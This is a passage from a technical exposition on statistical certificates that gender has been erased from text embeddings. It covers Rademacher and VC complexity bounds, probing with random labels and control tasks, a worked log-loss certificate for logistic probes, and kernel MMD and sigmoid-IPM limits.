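Larger families have too many rules to list, but the VC dimension limits how many different labellings a family can produce. The VC dimension of linear probes with a constant term on *d* coordinates is *d* + 1. These probes can label the origin and the *d* points one unit along each axis in every possible way, because the constant term sets the answer at the origin and each weight then sets the answer at one other point. No set of *d* + 2 points can be labelled in every way, because by Radon's theorem it splits into two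 groups whose convex hulls overlap, and no hyperplane separates such groups.

Sauer's lemma turns the VC dimension *h* into a count. On *n* ≥ *h* points, the number of labellings that the family can produce is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{h}\binom ni\;\le\;\left(\frac{en}{h}\right)^h$$

For *h* = 769 and *n* = 10,000, this is about $10^{1191}$, out of roughly $10^{3010}$ conceivable labellings.

The next step is to ask how well the best of *N* labellings can match coin flips. Let $Z_j$ be the average product of labelling *j* and the coin flips. For every *s* > 0,

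$$\mathbb E\max_j Z_j\;\le\;\frac1s\ln\sum_{j=1}^N\mathbb E\,e^{sZ_j}\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{s}+\frac{s}{2n}$$

The best choice of *s* gives $\sqrt{2\ln N/n}$, a result known as Massart's lemma. Inserting Sauer's count gives the standard VC bound on complexity:

$$\mathfrak R_n(V)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2h\ln(en/h)}{n}}$$

For linear probes on 768 coordinates and 10,000 texts, the bound is 0.74, so the floor is at most 87%. The true floor could be much lower, because the formula has to hold for the worst possible arrangement of points.

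We can also find a lower limit for the floor by calculating how well one linear probe fits random labels. A least-squares probe with 769 free numbers moves its output for each text towards that text's own label by 769/10,000, or 0.077, on average. The other labels add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.27. If all texts have about the same influence on the fit, this probe labels 61% of them correctly, and the best linear probe does at least as well. After perfect erasure, an engineer with 10,000 texts should expect an accuracy certificate of at least 62% for unrestricted linear probes, including the 1.2 points for sampling. By the same calculations, getting the floor down to 55% takes at least 49,000 texts, and 1.3 million are certainly enough.

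### Limiting the size of the weights

Doubling all the weights and the constant term leaves a linear probe's yes-or-no answers unchanged, so a cap on the weights does not lower $\mathfrak R_n(V)$ for accuracy. The cap matters a great deal for log loss, because the probe needs large weights to report confident probabilities.

Let *W* be the largest allowed length of the weight vector and *X* the largest length of an embedding. A linear probe's score is the product $\langle w,x\rangle$, leaving out the constant term for now. The weight vector that best matches the coin flips points in the direction of $\sum_i\sigma_ix_i$, so

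$$\sup_{\|w\|\le W}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\langle w,x_i\rangle=\frac Wn\left\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_ix_i\right\|$$

When we average the squared length of this sum over the coin flips, the products between different texts' embeddings cancel, leaving the sum of the embeddings' squared lengths, which is at most $nX^2$. The complexity of the scores is therefore at most $XW/\sqrt n$. This bound doesn't depend on the number of coordinates, so it also holds for kernel probes, which are linear in a very large or infinite set of features.

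Another option is to cap the sum of the absolute weights at *W* and the size of every coordinate at $X_\infty$. The limit is then $(X_\infty W/\sqrt n)\sqrt{2\ln(2d)}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The last factor is 3.8 for 768 coordinates and grows very slowly with $d$. This cap suits families of probes that may put large weights on only a few coordinates.

The theorem by Xu and colleagues uses the complexity of log probabilities instead of scores. For a label *y* of +1 or −1 and a score *s*, the log loss is $\ln(1+e^{-ys})$. Its slope in *s* stays between −1 and 1, so the losses of two probes on the same text can't differ by more than their scores. The contraction inequality, which Bartlett and Mendelson credit to Ledoux and Talagrand, then implies that the family's losses have at most the complexity of its scores. A constant term in the score, no larger than β, adds at most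 $\beta/\sqrt n$ to that complexity. If *XW* + β = 4, as in the earlier example where the scores stay between −4 and 4, the complexity of the losses is at most 0.04 nats for 10,000 texts.

The coin-flip identity also has a counterpart for log loss. Rewriting the loss gives

$$\ln(1+e^{-ys})=-\frac{ys}2+\ln\big(2\cosh(s/2)\big)\;\ge\;\ln2-\frac{ys}2$$

After perfect erasure, the lowest training loss therefore falls below ln 2 by an average of at most half the complexity of the scores. In the example, that limit is 0.02 nats, and the certificate adds 0.049 nats for sampling. With the same 10,000 texts, the engineer can expect a log-loss certificate of 0.07 nats or less, while her accuracy certificate is 62% or more.

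Definitions of Rademacher complexity differ, so anyone who combines these formulas should check which one each author uses. For threshold probes on two texts, the definition in the coin-flip identity gives a complexity of 0.75. Xu and colleagues' theorem uses the absolute value of the average product, which gives 1. Bartlett and Mendelson also multiply by 2, which gives 2, and their contraction inequality has an extra factor of 2 because of the absolute value. Taking the absolute value doesn't change the complexity of linear probes, because reversing the sign of a linear probe's output gives another linear probe. The log losses of these probes lack this symmetry, so the absolute value can change their complexity.

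### Covering the family

Some families have no small set of adjustable numbers and no weight vector to cap. Covering numbers still work for them. For real-valued probes, the usual distance between two probes is the root-mean-square difference of their outputs on the sample, and *N*(*u*) is the covering number at tolerance *u*. If no probe's root-mean-square output exceeds *c*, Dudley's entropy integral gives, for every ε between 0 and *c*/2,

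$$\mathfrak R_n(V)\;\le\;4\varepsilon+\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_\varepsilon^{c/2}\sqrt{\ln N(u)}\;du$$

The proof approximates each probe by a chain of probes from finer and finer covers. Each step in the chain is a small correction chosen from a finite list, so Massart's lemma bounds how well the best correction can match the coin flips. The integral adds up these bounds over all scales, and the term 4ε accounts for the differences that remain after the finest cover.

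Lipschitz probes are the standard example. Their output may take any shape whose slope stays within a fixed limit. Suppose the representations fill a *d*-dimensional cube. Approximating such a probe to within *u* requires a value for each small cell of the cube, so ln *N*(*u*) grows like the number of cells, $(1/u)^d$. For *d* > 2, the integral is of order $\varepsilon^{1-d/2}$. Choosing ε of order $n^{-1/d}$ balances the two terms, and the complexity decays like $n^{-1/d}$. A theorem by Bartlett and Mendelson shows the same pattern for a related measure of capacity. The rate is $n^{-1/2}$ when the exponent *p* is below 2, gains a logarithmic factor at 2, and slows to $n^{-1/p}$ above 2.

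No better proof would remove this slow rate. If *n* texts are spread through the cube, neighbours are about $n^{-1/d}$ apart, so a Lipschitz probe's output can rise or fall by about that much at every text, whatever the labels are. For *d* = 768 and *n* = 10,000, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.988, and halving it would take $2^{768}$ times as many texts. The value is smaller if the representations lie on a surface with few dimensions, for example 0.16 with five.

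Covering numbers can also tighten the VC bound by removing its logarithm. Bartlett and Mendelson combine Dudley's method with a covering bound by Haussler to show that the complexity is of order $\sqrt{h/n}$. For threshold probes on 10,000 texts, the formula with the logarithm gives 0.045, while a random-walk calculation puts the true complexity at about 0.016.

The VC bound suits accuracy with a modest number of coordinates, and a norm cap suits log loss. Covering numbers suit families defined by smoothness, or cases where removing a logarithm from the bound matters.

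It is easy to get a constant wrong in proofs like these. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, wrote several of them in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. Their library covers the two-sided bound with its factor of 2, both limits for linear probes with capped weights, and Dudley's integral with the constants 4 and 12.

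The work also exposed a condition that textbooks usually leave implicit, which is needed because the probability of an event involving the best of infinitely many probes isn't automatically well defined. Sonoda and colleagues prove their tail bound for countable families, and for larger ones whose outputs vary continuously with their parameters. Scores and log losses of linear probes satisfy the continuity condition, but yes-or-no answers don't, because they jump when a weight crosses a boundary. The countable version still covers yes-or-no probes with rational weights, the only weights a computer can store. The machine check doesn't cover whether the texts are independent draws or whether the embeddings stay within the cap *X*.

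### Measuring the floor with random labels

Instead of relying on worst-case formulas, the engineer can estimate the floor on real representations. She replaces the labels with fair coin flips and finds the best training accuracy that any probe in V reaches on them, which is an estimate of the floor. One set of coin flips is often enough. Bartlett and Mendelson prove a deviation bound which implies that, for linear probes and 10,000 texts, an estimate from one set is within 1.4 percentage points of the floor with 95% probability.

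This measurement uses no gender labels, so she can run it on unlabelled texts while she is still choosing V and the sample size. These should be different texts from the certification sample, because she has to fix V before drawing that sample.

Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, proposed a variant that uses the real labels. They split the sample into halves and look for the probe whose error differs most between them, a difference they call the maximum discrepancy. To find it, they flip every label in one half and train on the combined data. If $\hat L^{(1)}$ and $\hat L^{(2)}$ are a probe's error rates on the two halves with the original labels, its error rate after flipping the first half is

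$$\frac{1-\hat L^{(1)}(f)+\hat L^{(2)}(f)}{2}$$

The probe with the lowest error on the altered data therefore has the largest discrepancy. If its accuracy there is 62%, the maximum discrepancy is 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24. Any real association between gender and the embedding is reversed between the two halves, so a probe can't use it to predict the labels in both.

In the example with 20 texts, Anguita and colleagues calculated a maximum discrepancy of 25.3% when the labels were unrelated to the representation and 17.1% when the representation determined the label. The Rademacher complexity was 24.6% in both cases because it doesn't depend on the labels. Random labels are therefore the slightly better choice after a successful erasure, which leaves the labels unrelated to the representation.

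Anguita and colleagues also tried a heuristic that splits the sample into two halves as similar as possible. In their example, both capacity terms dropped to zero and the bounds matched the true error exactly. The heuristic is unsuitable for a certificate, because the best rule in that example still fits 62.3% of coin-flip labels, so a zero correction for overfitting can't be right in general.

Like the certificate itself, these estimates need the true training optimum. A solver that stops short of it makes the family look less flexible than it is. Bartlett and colleagues point out that their theorem still applies if the algorithm searches only part of the family. That is fine for estimating a trained model's error, but here the result would cover only the part searched. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019) describes a common workaround for a similar discrepancy, which is to replace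 the count of errors with a convex upper bound that a solver can minimise. However, the resulting probe's accuracy is only a lower limit on the optimum. Log loss with capped weights avoids this problem, so refitting on random labels works as intended. The complexity of the scores is even easier to measure. The engineer flips a coin to set the sign of each embedding, adds up the signed vectors and multiplies the length of the sum by *W*/*n*.

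Comparing the training optimum on the real labels with the measured floor can test for leakage, but the difference between them isn't an upper limit on leakage. If the real labels give 61.5% and random ones 61.4%, the test is reasonable and finds no leakage. But a family that can label the sample in every possible way reaches 100% on both kinds of label, so the difference is zero even if one of its probes predicts gender perfectly on fresh texts.

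### Control tasks

Researchers who study language models also test probes on random labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) wanted to avoid crediting a representation with knowledge that the probe had learned by itself, which is the opposite error from a false certificate. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to predict each word's part of speech. For a control task, they gave each distinct word one of 45 tags, drawn at random so that each tag was about as common as in the real data, and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can only learn these tags by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

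| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |

The networks were hardly better than the linear probe at the real task but far better at memorising. Dropout, a popular way of restraining probes, lowered the selectivity of the two-layer network to 3.4. Shrinking the hidden layer of the one-layer network from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6, and accuracy on the real task barely changed. On a second task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, the one-layer network scored 92.3% with real labels and 93.0% on the control.

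Control-task accuracy and Rademacher complexity both measure how well probes fit random labels, but they can differ widely. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best probe in the family fits a sample in which a separate coin flip labels each example. Hewitt and Liang instead gave each word one random label, which it kept wherever it appeared, and measured one trained probe's accuracy on held-out text. If every token had its own random label, held-out accuracy would be at chance for any probe, however flexible.

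Suppose a text contains only ten distinct words, each occurring 1,000 times, and the representation identifies the word but nothing else. A family that can assign either of two labels to each word reaches 100% on a control task. Its Rademacher complexity on the 10,000 tokens is only about 0.025, because it must give every occurrence of a word the same label, while the random labels it is tested against are drawn separately for each occurrence. The floor for an accuracy certificate is 51.3%. An engineer who rejected this family because of its control-task score would be rejecting a nearly ideal one.

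Control-task accuracy also depends on how easily a probe can identify words from the representation. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate (96.6%) than one on the first layer, but more selective (31.4). They suggested that word identity is harder to read from the second layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on a control task, which would have ranked it as the least selective in the comparison, but a test with random models ranked it as the most selective. The paper attributes this disagreement to the assumption that a representation can't contain information about random tags. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike language, because even a word such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb, always has the same tag, and the ideal model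 just memorises.

Control tasks are still in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of thought will succeed. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position in the chain. All 50 probes at the layers in the main text beat this control. The average margin in AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, is 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The shuffled labels resemble the random labels used to measure Rademacher complexity, but the paper scores the control probes on held-out data, where memorised labels don't help. The only thing those probes can learn from the shuffled labels that helps there is that patching succeeds more often at some positions than at others.

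## A worked certificate for linear and kernel probes

Logistic probes with capped weights are the easiest useful family to certify. A solver can get very close to their lowest training loss and prove how close it is. The engineer who erased gender from 768-dimensional embeddings can therefore give her colleague a numerical bound on how well any probe in this family can recover it.

### The family and the loss

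She measures leakage in log loss. V contains the logistic probes whose scores (the weighted sum plus the constant) always lie between −1.85 and 1.85. To enforce this, she requires *XW* + β ≤ 1.85, where *X*, *W* and β are the caps on the embeddings, weights and constant term from the previous section. The probabilities then stay between 0.136 and 0.864, so a probe's loss on any text is at most 2 nats.

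The limit *X* has to hold for every text, including those she has never seen. The simplest way to guarantee this is to shorten any embedding longer than *X* before releasing it. Shortening isn't linear, so it can bring back a difference between the average embeddings of women and men that the erasure had removed. She therefore has to certify the shortened embeddings that recipients will get.

### Planning the sample size

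Before collecting any texts, the engineer can predict how much the fit to noise and the slack for sampling error will add to the certificate.

Wilks's theorem predicts the fit to noise. Sur, Chen and Candès (2017), in *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression*, give the version for logistic regression. When irrelevant variables enter the model, twice the resulting improvement in total log loss approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per variable. The average of a chi-square distribution equals its degrees of freedom. After perfect erasure all 768 coordinates are irrelevant, so the total training loss falls by about 384 nats, however many texts there are. The average loss per text falls by *d*/(2*n*), where *d* is the number of coordinates. With 100,000 texts and δ = 0.05, she can expect a certificate of about

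$$\frac{d}{2n}+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}=0.0038+0.0077\approx 0.012\ \text{nats}$$

Wilks's theorem assumes that *d* stays fixed as *n* grows, so the formula needs many more texts than coordinates. She has 130 texts per coordinate, which should keep the error small. The formula also ignores the cap on the weights. A cap can only reduce overfitting, so the plan is slightly pessimistic. By the limit from the previous section (half the complexity of the scores), the average fall is at most 0.0029 nats here.

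She sets the tolerance ε at 0.012 nats. The formula gives a sample size of about 95,000 texts, which she rounds up to 100,000. A tolerance of 0.01 nats would take about 125,000. These figures assume perfect erasure. If the erasure left 0.005 nats of real leakage, she would probably miss her tolerance with 100,000 texts, so anyone who expects a small leak would need a larger sample.

### Drawing the texts

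The engineer now collects 50,000 texts by women and 50,000 by men. She must not have used any of them to fit the erasure map, choose *X* or compare families of probes. She takes one text per author, because several texts by the same person aren't independent draws.

The bound still holds when the number of texts in each group is fixed, because Hoeffding's inequality requires the losses to be independent but doesn't require them to be identically distributed. The expected average loss on such a sample equals the loss on a balanced population, so the certificate applies to that balanced population, even if 80% of the authors in the recipients' data are men.

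### A proven lower limit on the training loss

Next she minimises the average log loss over all probes in V. The solver stops slightly above the true minimum, but the certificate needs a number at or below that minimum.

For any number α between 0 and 1, let $h(\alpha)=-\alpha\ln\alpha-(1-\alpha)\ln(1-\alpha)$. The log loss curve lies on or above each of its tangent lines, which means that

$$\ln(1+e^{-z})\;\ge\;h(\alpha)-\alpha z$$

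Here *z* is the score multiplied by the label, +1 or −1. She picks one $\alpha_i$ for each text, averages these inequalities and then assumes the worst weight vector and constant that the caps allow:

$$\min_{f\in V}\hat L(f)\;\ge\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h(\alpha_i)\;-\;W\left\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i y_i x_i\right\|\;-\;\beta\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i y_i\right|$$

The right-hand side is the dual value, which is a lower bound on the minimum loss for any choice of the $\alpha_i$. If $\alpha_i$ is the probability that the trained probe gives to the *wrong* label of text *i*, the dual value approaches the minimum loss as training converges. The difference between the probe's loss and the dual value is the duality gap.

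A sceptical reader who has the data and the list of $\alpha_i$ can also recompute the right-hand side in one pass, without trusting the solver or repeating the training.

Suppose the solver stops at a loss of 0.6908 and the dual value is 0.6905. The engineer uses 0.6905:

$$\text{leakage}\;\le\;0.6931-0.6905+0.0077\;\approx\;0.0104\ \text{nats}$$

This is below her tolerance, so she can state the result: *with 95% confidence over the draw of 100,000 texts by different authors, half of them women, no logistic probe with XW + β ≤ 1.85 extracts more than 0.0104 nats of V-information about the author's gender from the released embeddings.* She should report the values of *X*, *W* and β with this result and describe the texts.

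### Larger caps and larger embeddings

A family with more confident probes needs a larger cap, and the slack grows in proportion to the cap. The table shows the results to expect after perfect erasure, in nats and at 95% confidence.

| Coordinates | Texts | Largest loss | Fall in training loss | One-sided slack | Expected certificate | Theorem 1 margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 100,000 | 2 | 0.0038 | 0.0077 | 0.012 | 0.058 |
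| 768 | 100,000 | 20 | 0.0038 | 0.077 | 0.081 | 0.60 |
| 4,096 | 410,000 | 2 | 0.0050 | 0.0038 | 0.009 | 0.029 |

With scores up to 20, the slack makes up nearly all of the certificate. The last column gives the margin that Xu and colleagues' two-sided theorem would add instead of the slack. In the second row this margin is 0.60 nats, close to the bound of 0.693 nats that holds in any case. These margins use a complexity limit that omits the absolute value in the theorem's definition. Including it could raise the margin to as much as 0.088 in the first row and 0.86 in the second, which would make the second bound vacuous.

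A wider embedding need not weaken the certificate if the number of texts grows in proportion. The fall in training loss depends only on the number of texts per coordinate, so it is 0.005 nats for 4,096 coordinates with 100 texts per coordinate. The larger sample also halves the slack, so the certificate is tighter than for the smaller embedding.

If the engineer doesn't know which cap her colleague will accept, she can certify several on the same texts by splitting δ among them. Splitting it equally among four caps makes each slack about 21% larger.

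### Too few texts

Wilks's formula is badly wrong when the number of texts is only a few times the number of coordinates. Sur and colleagues proved that the chi-square distribution must then be scaled up, by a factor of about 1.5 when *d*/*n* is 0.3. Their theorem covers removing a fixed number of variables rather than all of them, but every variable tested this way appears to improve the fit more than Wilks's theorem predicts. *On the Phase Transition of Wilk's Phenomenon* (2020) describes similar failures for other likelihood ratio tests in high dimensions.

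This matters to anyone who checks for leakage with the p-values in a standard statistics package. Sur and colleagues simulated 4,000 observations of 1,200 variables with coin-flip labels. Over 400 trials, the software's 480,000 p-values were far from uniform, with so many small ones that an auditor would find leaks that don't exist. The certificate avoids this problem because it uses Wilks's theorem only to plan the sample size. If the theorem's prediction is wrong, the certificate is looser than planned but still valid.

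With still fewer texts, logistic probes without a cap become useless for certification. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) restates Thomas Cover's 1965 result for coin-flip labels in high dimensions. A linear boundary almost certainly separates the two groups perfectly if *n* is less than 2*d*, and almost certainly cannot if *n* is more than 2*d*. When the groups are separable, ever larger weights push the training loss towards zero, so the certificate is at least ln 2 however well the erasure worked. At *n* = 2*d*, Wilks's formula predicts a fall in training loss of only 0.25 nats.

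For 768 coordinates and a constant term, the threshold is 1,538 texts. By Cover's count of the possible labellings, the chance of perfect separation falls from above 99.9% with 1,400 texts to below 0.1% with 1,700.

Unbalanced labels raise the number of texts needed to avoid separation. Candès and Sur calculated that when 90% of the labels are the same, separation occurs once *d*/*n* exceeds 0.255. With 768 coordinates, that means fewer than about 3,000 texts. In their simulations with 4,000 observations, separation never occurred when *d*/*n* was below 0.24 and always occurred when it was above 0.28. They also proved that a real association between the labels and the variables makes separation easier.

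The theorem by Candès and Sur assumes Gaussian variables, and text embeddings aren't Gaussian. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the threshold to the wider class of elliptical distributions. In *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2022) put random labels on three collections of real images, passed the images through standard feature maps and trained linear classifiers. The training loss closely followed the curve for Gaussian data. They proved the same for certain mixtures of Gaussian clouds, which can have several separate clusters. This makes the Gaussian results a reasonable planning tool for embeddings too, but the certificate itself shouldn't rely on them.

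Gerace and colleagues note that the rank of the data replaces *d* when some coordinates are redundant. For example, removing one direction from a 768-dimensional embedding leaves 767 effective coordinates.

A tight cap on the scores prevents the collapse. With 1,500 texts and scores up to 1.85, the training loss falls by at most 0.024 nats on average, even though an uncapped probe could fit the labels perfectly. The slack is 0.063 nats, so the certificate averages at most 0.087 nats. With scores up to 20, the slack alone is 0.63 nats, and fitting noise can easily make up the rest.

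### From nats to accuracy

The colleague may find 0.0104 nats hard to interpret and ask for a limit on accuracy instead. Certifying accuracy directly requires finding the largest number of texts that a single linear probe can label correctly, which is hard.

Solving a linear programme, a type of problem that solvers handle efficiently, shows whether a linear probe can label *all* the texts correctly. Candès and Sur used this method, which looks for weights that put every text on the correct side of the boundary. If no such weights exist, somebody has to choose which texts the probe may get wrong, and different choices lead to different boundaries. By Sauer's lemma, linear probes on 768 coordinates can produce up to about $10^{1960}$ labellings of 100,000 texts, which is too many to try.

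Adjusting the weights gradually doesn't reliably find the probe with the fewest errors either. A small change in the weights usually leaves the number of errors unchanged, so it doesn't show which direction reduces them. The solver can also stop at a probe that makes fewer errors than any nearby probe but many more than the best one. For log loss, convexity rules this out, and the dual value proves that a probe is close to the best. In general, no comparable proof can be computed efficiently for the number of errors.

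The alternative is to convert nats into accuracy. Suppose some classifier is right with probability 1/2 + *g* on balanced labels. We can turn it into a probe that assigns probability 1/2 + *g* to whichever label the classifier picks. This is the calibrated version of the classifier, since its stated confidence equals its accuracy. Its average log loss is *h*(1/2 + *g*), so if V contains it,

$$I_V\;\ge\;\ln 2-h\!\left(\tfrac12+g\right)\;\ge\;2g^2$$

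A limit of ε nats would then keep accuracy at or below $\frac12+\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. For 0.0104 nats, that is 57.2%.

The engineer can't give her colleague this figure, because logistic probes don't include the calibrated versions of hard thresholds. The calibrated version of a linear classifier is equally confident about every text on the same side of the boundary, while a logistic probe becomes more confident further away from it. In the earlier example with outliers, the V-information was zero, but a linear rule had 90% accuracy.

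The cap on the weights creates the same problem even without outliers. Suppose all embeddings have length *X* and point in uniformly random directions in 768 dimensions, and an author is a woman exactly when coordinate 1 is positive. A linear threshold on that coordinate classifies every author correctly. But coordinate 1 is typically only about 1/28 of the embedding's length, so even the largest permitted weight gives scores of around 0.07. The probe therefore assigns a probability of about 52% to the correct label, and the V-information is only 0.026 nats.

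If noise is added, the sign of coordinate 1 matches gender only some of the time. When the threshold's accuracy is about 71%, the V-information drops to 0.0104 nats. The engineer's certificate would be true for this population, yet a recipient could guess gender correctly for seven authors in ten.

Allowing scores up to 20 doesn't help. It raises the V-information of the noiseless population to 0.23 nats but also raises the expected certificate to 0.081, which is still compatible with a threshold that is right 75% of the time.

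Adding the calibrated thresholds to V would make the conversion valid. But finding the lowest training loss would then include finding the best threshold, which is the hard problem that log loss was supposed to avoid.

### Kernel probes and the maximum mean discrepancy

The methods for linear probes also work for some curved boundaries. A kernel *k*(*x*, *x*′) measures how similar two embeddings are. The Gaussian kernel, $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/(2\sigma^2)}$, equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, more slowly if the width σ is large. A kernel probe's score is a weighted sum of the input embedding's similarities to a set of reference embeddings. The probe is also a linear probe on a different, often infinite, list of features φ(*x*), chosen so that the inner product of φ(*x*) and φ(*x*′) is *k*(*x*, *x*′). The probe's norm is the length of its weight vector in that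 feature space.

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) studies the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the largest difference that any probe with a norm of at most 1 can produce between two groups' average scores. For a probe with weight vector *f*, the difference is $\langle f,\mu_1-\mu_0\rangle$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average features of women's and men's texts. The difference is largest when *f* points in the direction of $\mu_1-\mu_0$, so the MMD is the distance between the two averages.

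On a sample, this distance depends only on similarities between pairs of texts. With *m* embeddings $x_i$ by women and *m* embeddings $z_i$ by men,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac1{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^m\sum_{j=1}^m\big[k(x_i,x_j)+k(z_i,z_j)-2k(x_i,z_j)\big]$$

The formula gives the exact training optimum for this family, with no solver and no duality gap. However, it has to cover every pair of texts, which is about five billion pairs for 100,000 texts.

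The example with two binary coordinates, where the label is 1 exactly when they differ, is small enough to work out by hand. Logistic probes have zero V-information about this label. Call the kernel's value for two neighbouring corners of the square *a*. For diagonally opposite corners it is then $a^2$, because the squared distance is twice as large. Two random texts with the same label sit at the same corner or at opposite corners, so their average similarity is $(1+a^2)/2$. Two texts with different labels always sit at neighbouring corners, so theirs is *a*. Therefore

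$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=1+a^2-2a=(1-a)^2$$

and the MMD is 1 − *a*. With σ = 1, *a* is 0.607 and the MMD is 0.393. The best probe gives one label an average score 0.393 higher than the other, so the Gaussian kernel finds a dependence that linear averages miss.

For kernel values between 0 and *K*, Gretton and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\big|\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}-\mathrm{MMD}\big|\;\le\;4\sqrt{\frac Km}+2\sqrt{\frac{K\ln(2/\delta)}m}$$

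The error shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$ and doesn't depend on the number of coordinates. With 50,000 texts per group, *K* = 1 and δ = 0.05, it is at most 0.035.

The one-sided argument for log loss works here too. The best probe's scores for any two texts differ by at most $\sqrt{2K}$, so Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}\;\le\;\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}+\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln(1/\delta)}m}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The slack is now 0.011. Another bound by Gretton and colleagues implies that the sample MMD averages at most $\sqrt{2K/m}$, or 0.006, after perfect erasure. The engineer can therefore expect a limit of about 0.017.

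She can also convert this limit into nats. Log loss is at least ln 2 minus half the product of score and label, so on balanced labels a family of logistic kernel probes with norm at most *W* has

$$I_V\;\le\;\frac W4\,\mathrm{MMD}$$

Adding a constant term makes no difference, because it shifts the scores of both groups equally. For probes with norm at most 4, an MMD of 0.017 limits V-information to at most 0.017 nats.

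### What a limit on the MMD leaves out

The limit on the norm matters as much here as the cap on linear weights did. In the example with two binary coordinates, a Gaussian kernel with σ = 10 has an MMD of 0.005. This is below the engineer's limit of 0.017, so the engineer couldn't distinguish it from perfect erasure. Yet the best probe's score is positive for one label and negative for the other, so thresholding it at zero reveals the label for every text. Even without a threshold, a probe with a norm of 200 can make the average scores for the two labels differ by about 1.

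In principle, a Gaussian kernel can detect any difference between two distributions. Gretton and colleagues cite the result that its population MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. A population MMD of exactly zero would therefore rule out every probe, but a sample can only show that the MMD is small.

Gretton and colleagues also give an example of two distributions that no test can reliably tell apart at a fixed sample size. They draw *m*² points from a distribution *p* and define *q* as a random choice from these points. More than 63% of the time, *m* draws from *q* contain no repeats and so look exactly like *m* draws from *p*. For *m* = 1,000 and a continuous *p*, a probe that has stored the million points can recognise every draw from *q*, but the MMD between *p* and *q* is typically no more than about 0.001 for a Gaussian kernel. The certificate still holds because a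 probe that stores a million points needs a very large norm.

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023), in *FARE*, object to certificates that cover only kernel models, because whoever publishes a representation cannot control which models the recipients train. This objection is strong when strangers receive the embeddings, but weaker inside a company that fixes the probe family in its own software and can enforce the norm bound. Even there, the certificate applies only to the chosen kernel, since erasing a concept for one kernel can leave it readable with another.

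### From one sigmoid to richer prediction heads

A guarantee for a simple family would be more useful if it extended automatically to larger ones. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved results of this kind in *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric*. They wanted to train an encoder whose output is safe for later users to combine with their own prediction heads, the models that turn a representation into a decision such as whether to grant a loan.

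During training, they compare the groups using only single sigmoid units, which are logistic probes with no cap on the weights. Their measure, the sigmoid IPM (integral probability metric), is the largest difference in average output between the groups that any such unit can produce. The MMD has the same form but uses kernel probes of norm 1.

The sigmoid IPM is zero only if the groups' representations have identical distributions, so a value of zero would rule out leakage to any probe. V-information for logistic probes uses the same functions, but a value of zero is a much weaker condition. In the example with two binary coordinates, V-information is zero and the sigmoid IPM is 0.5. A steep sigmoid can single out one corner of the square, which contains half the texts with one label and none with the other. The measures differ because log loss penalizes this sigmoid for its confident mistakes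 at the other corners, while the IPM compares only average outputs.

Kim and colleagues then consider values *s* of the sigmoid IPM that are small but not zero. They prove two limits on how much a head's average output can differ between groups:

- For heads that a network with one hidden layer can approximate well, the difference is at most a constant times $s^{1/3}$.
- For very smooth heads, it is at most a constant times *s*. These include kernel probes with a Gaussian kernel and a bounded norm.

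The same limits, with other constants, hold for the average of the head's output raised to any fixed power.

The cube root makes the limit shrink slowly as the number of texts grows. With 50,000 texts per group, the one-sided slack for the sigmoid IPM is 0.0077. Even if the sample value were zero and the constant were 1, the limit for the first kind of head would be 0.20. Cutting it to 0.10 would take about 60 times as many texts, or six million in total. Kim and colleagues say that the exponent may not be the best possible.

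An auditor couldn't calculate even the 0.20, because the theorems only state that the constants exist. The theorems also concern the population value of the IPM, so a certificate would need a separate step from sample to population. That step requires the largest difference over all sigmoids, and sigmoids with unlimited weights come arbitrarily close to hard thresholds. Finding the exact maximum is therefore hard for the same reason as minimising the number of errors. During training, Kim and colleagues take only a few gradient steps per update, which is reasonable for learning a representation but doesn't prove an upper limit on that maximum.

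The theorems also don't cover hard decisions, such as whether to grant or refuse a loan. The share of approvals in each group is the average of a thresholded output. Kim and colleagues cover powers of the output and argue that combinations of low powers approximate reasonably smooth functions, but a threshold function isn't smooth because it jumps.

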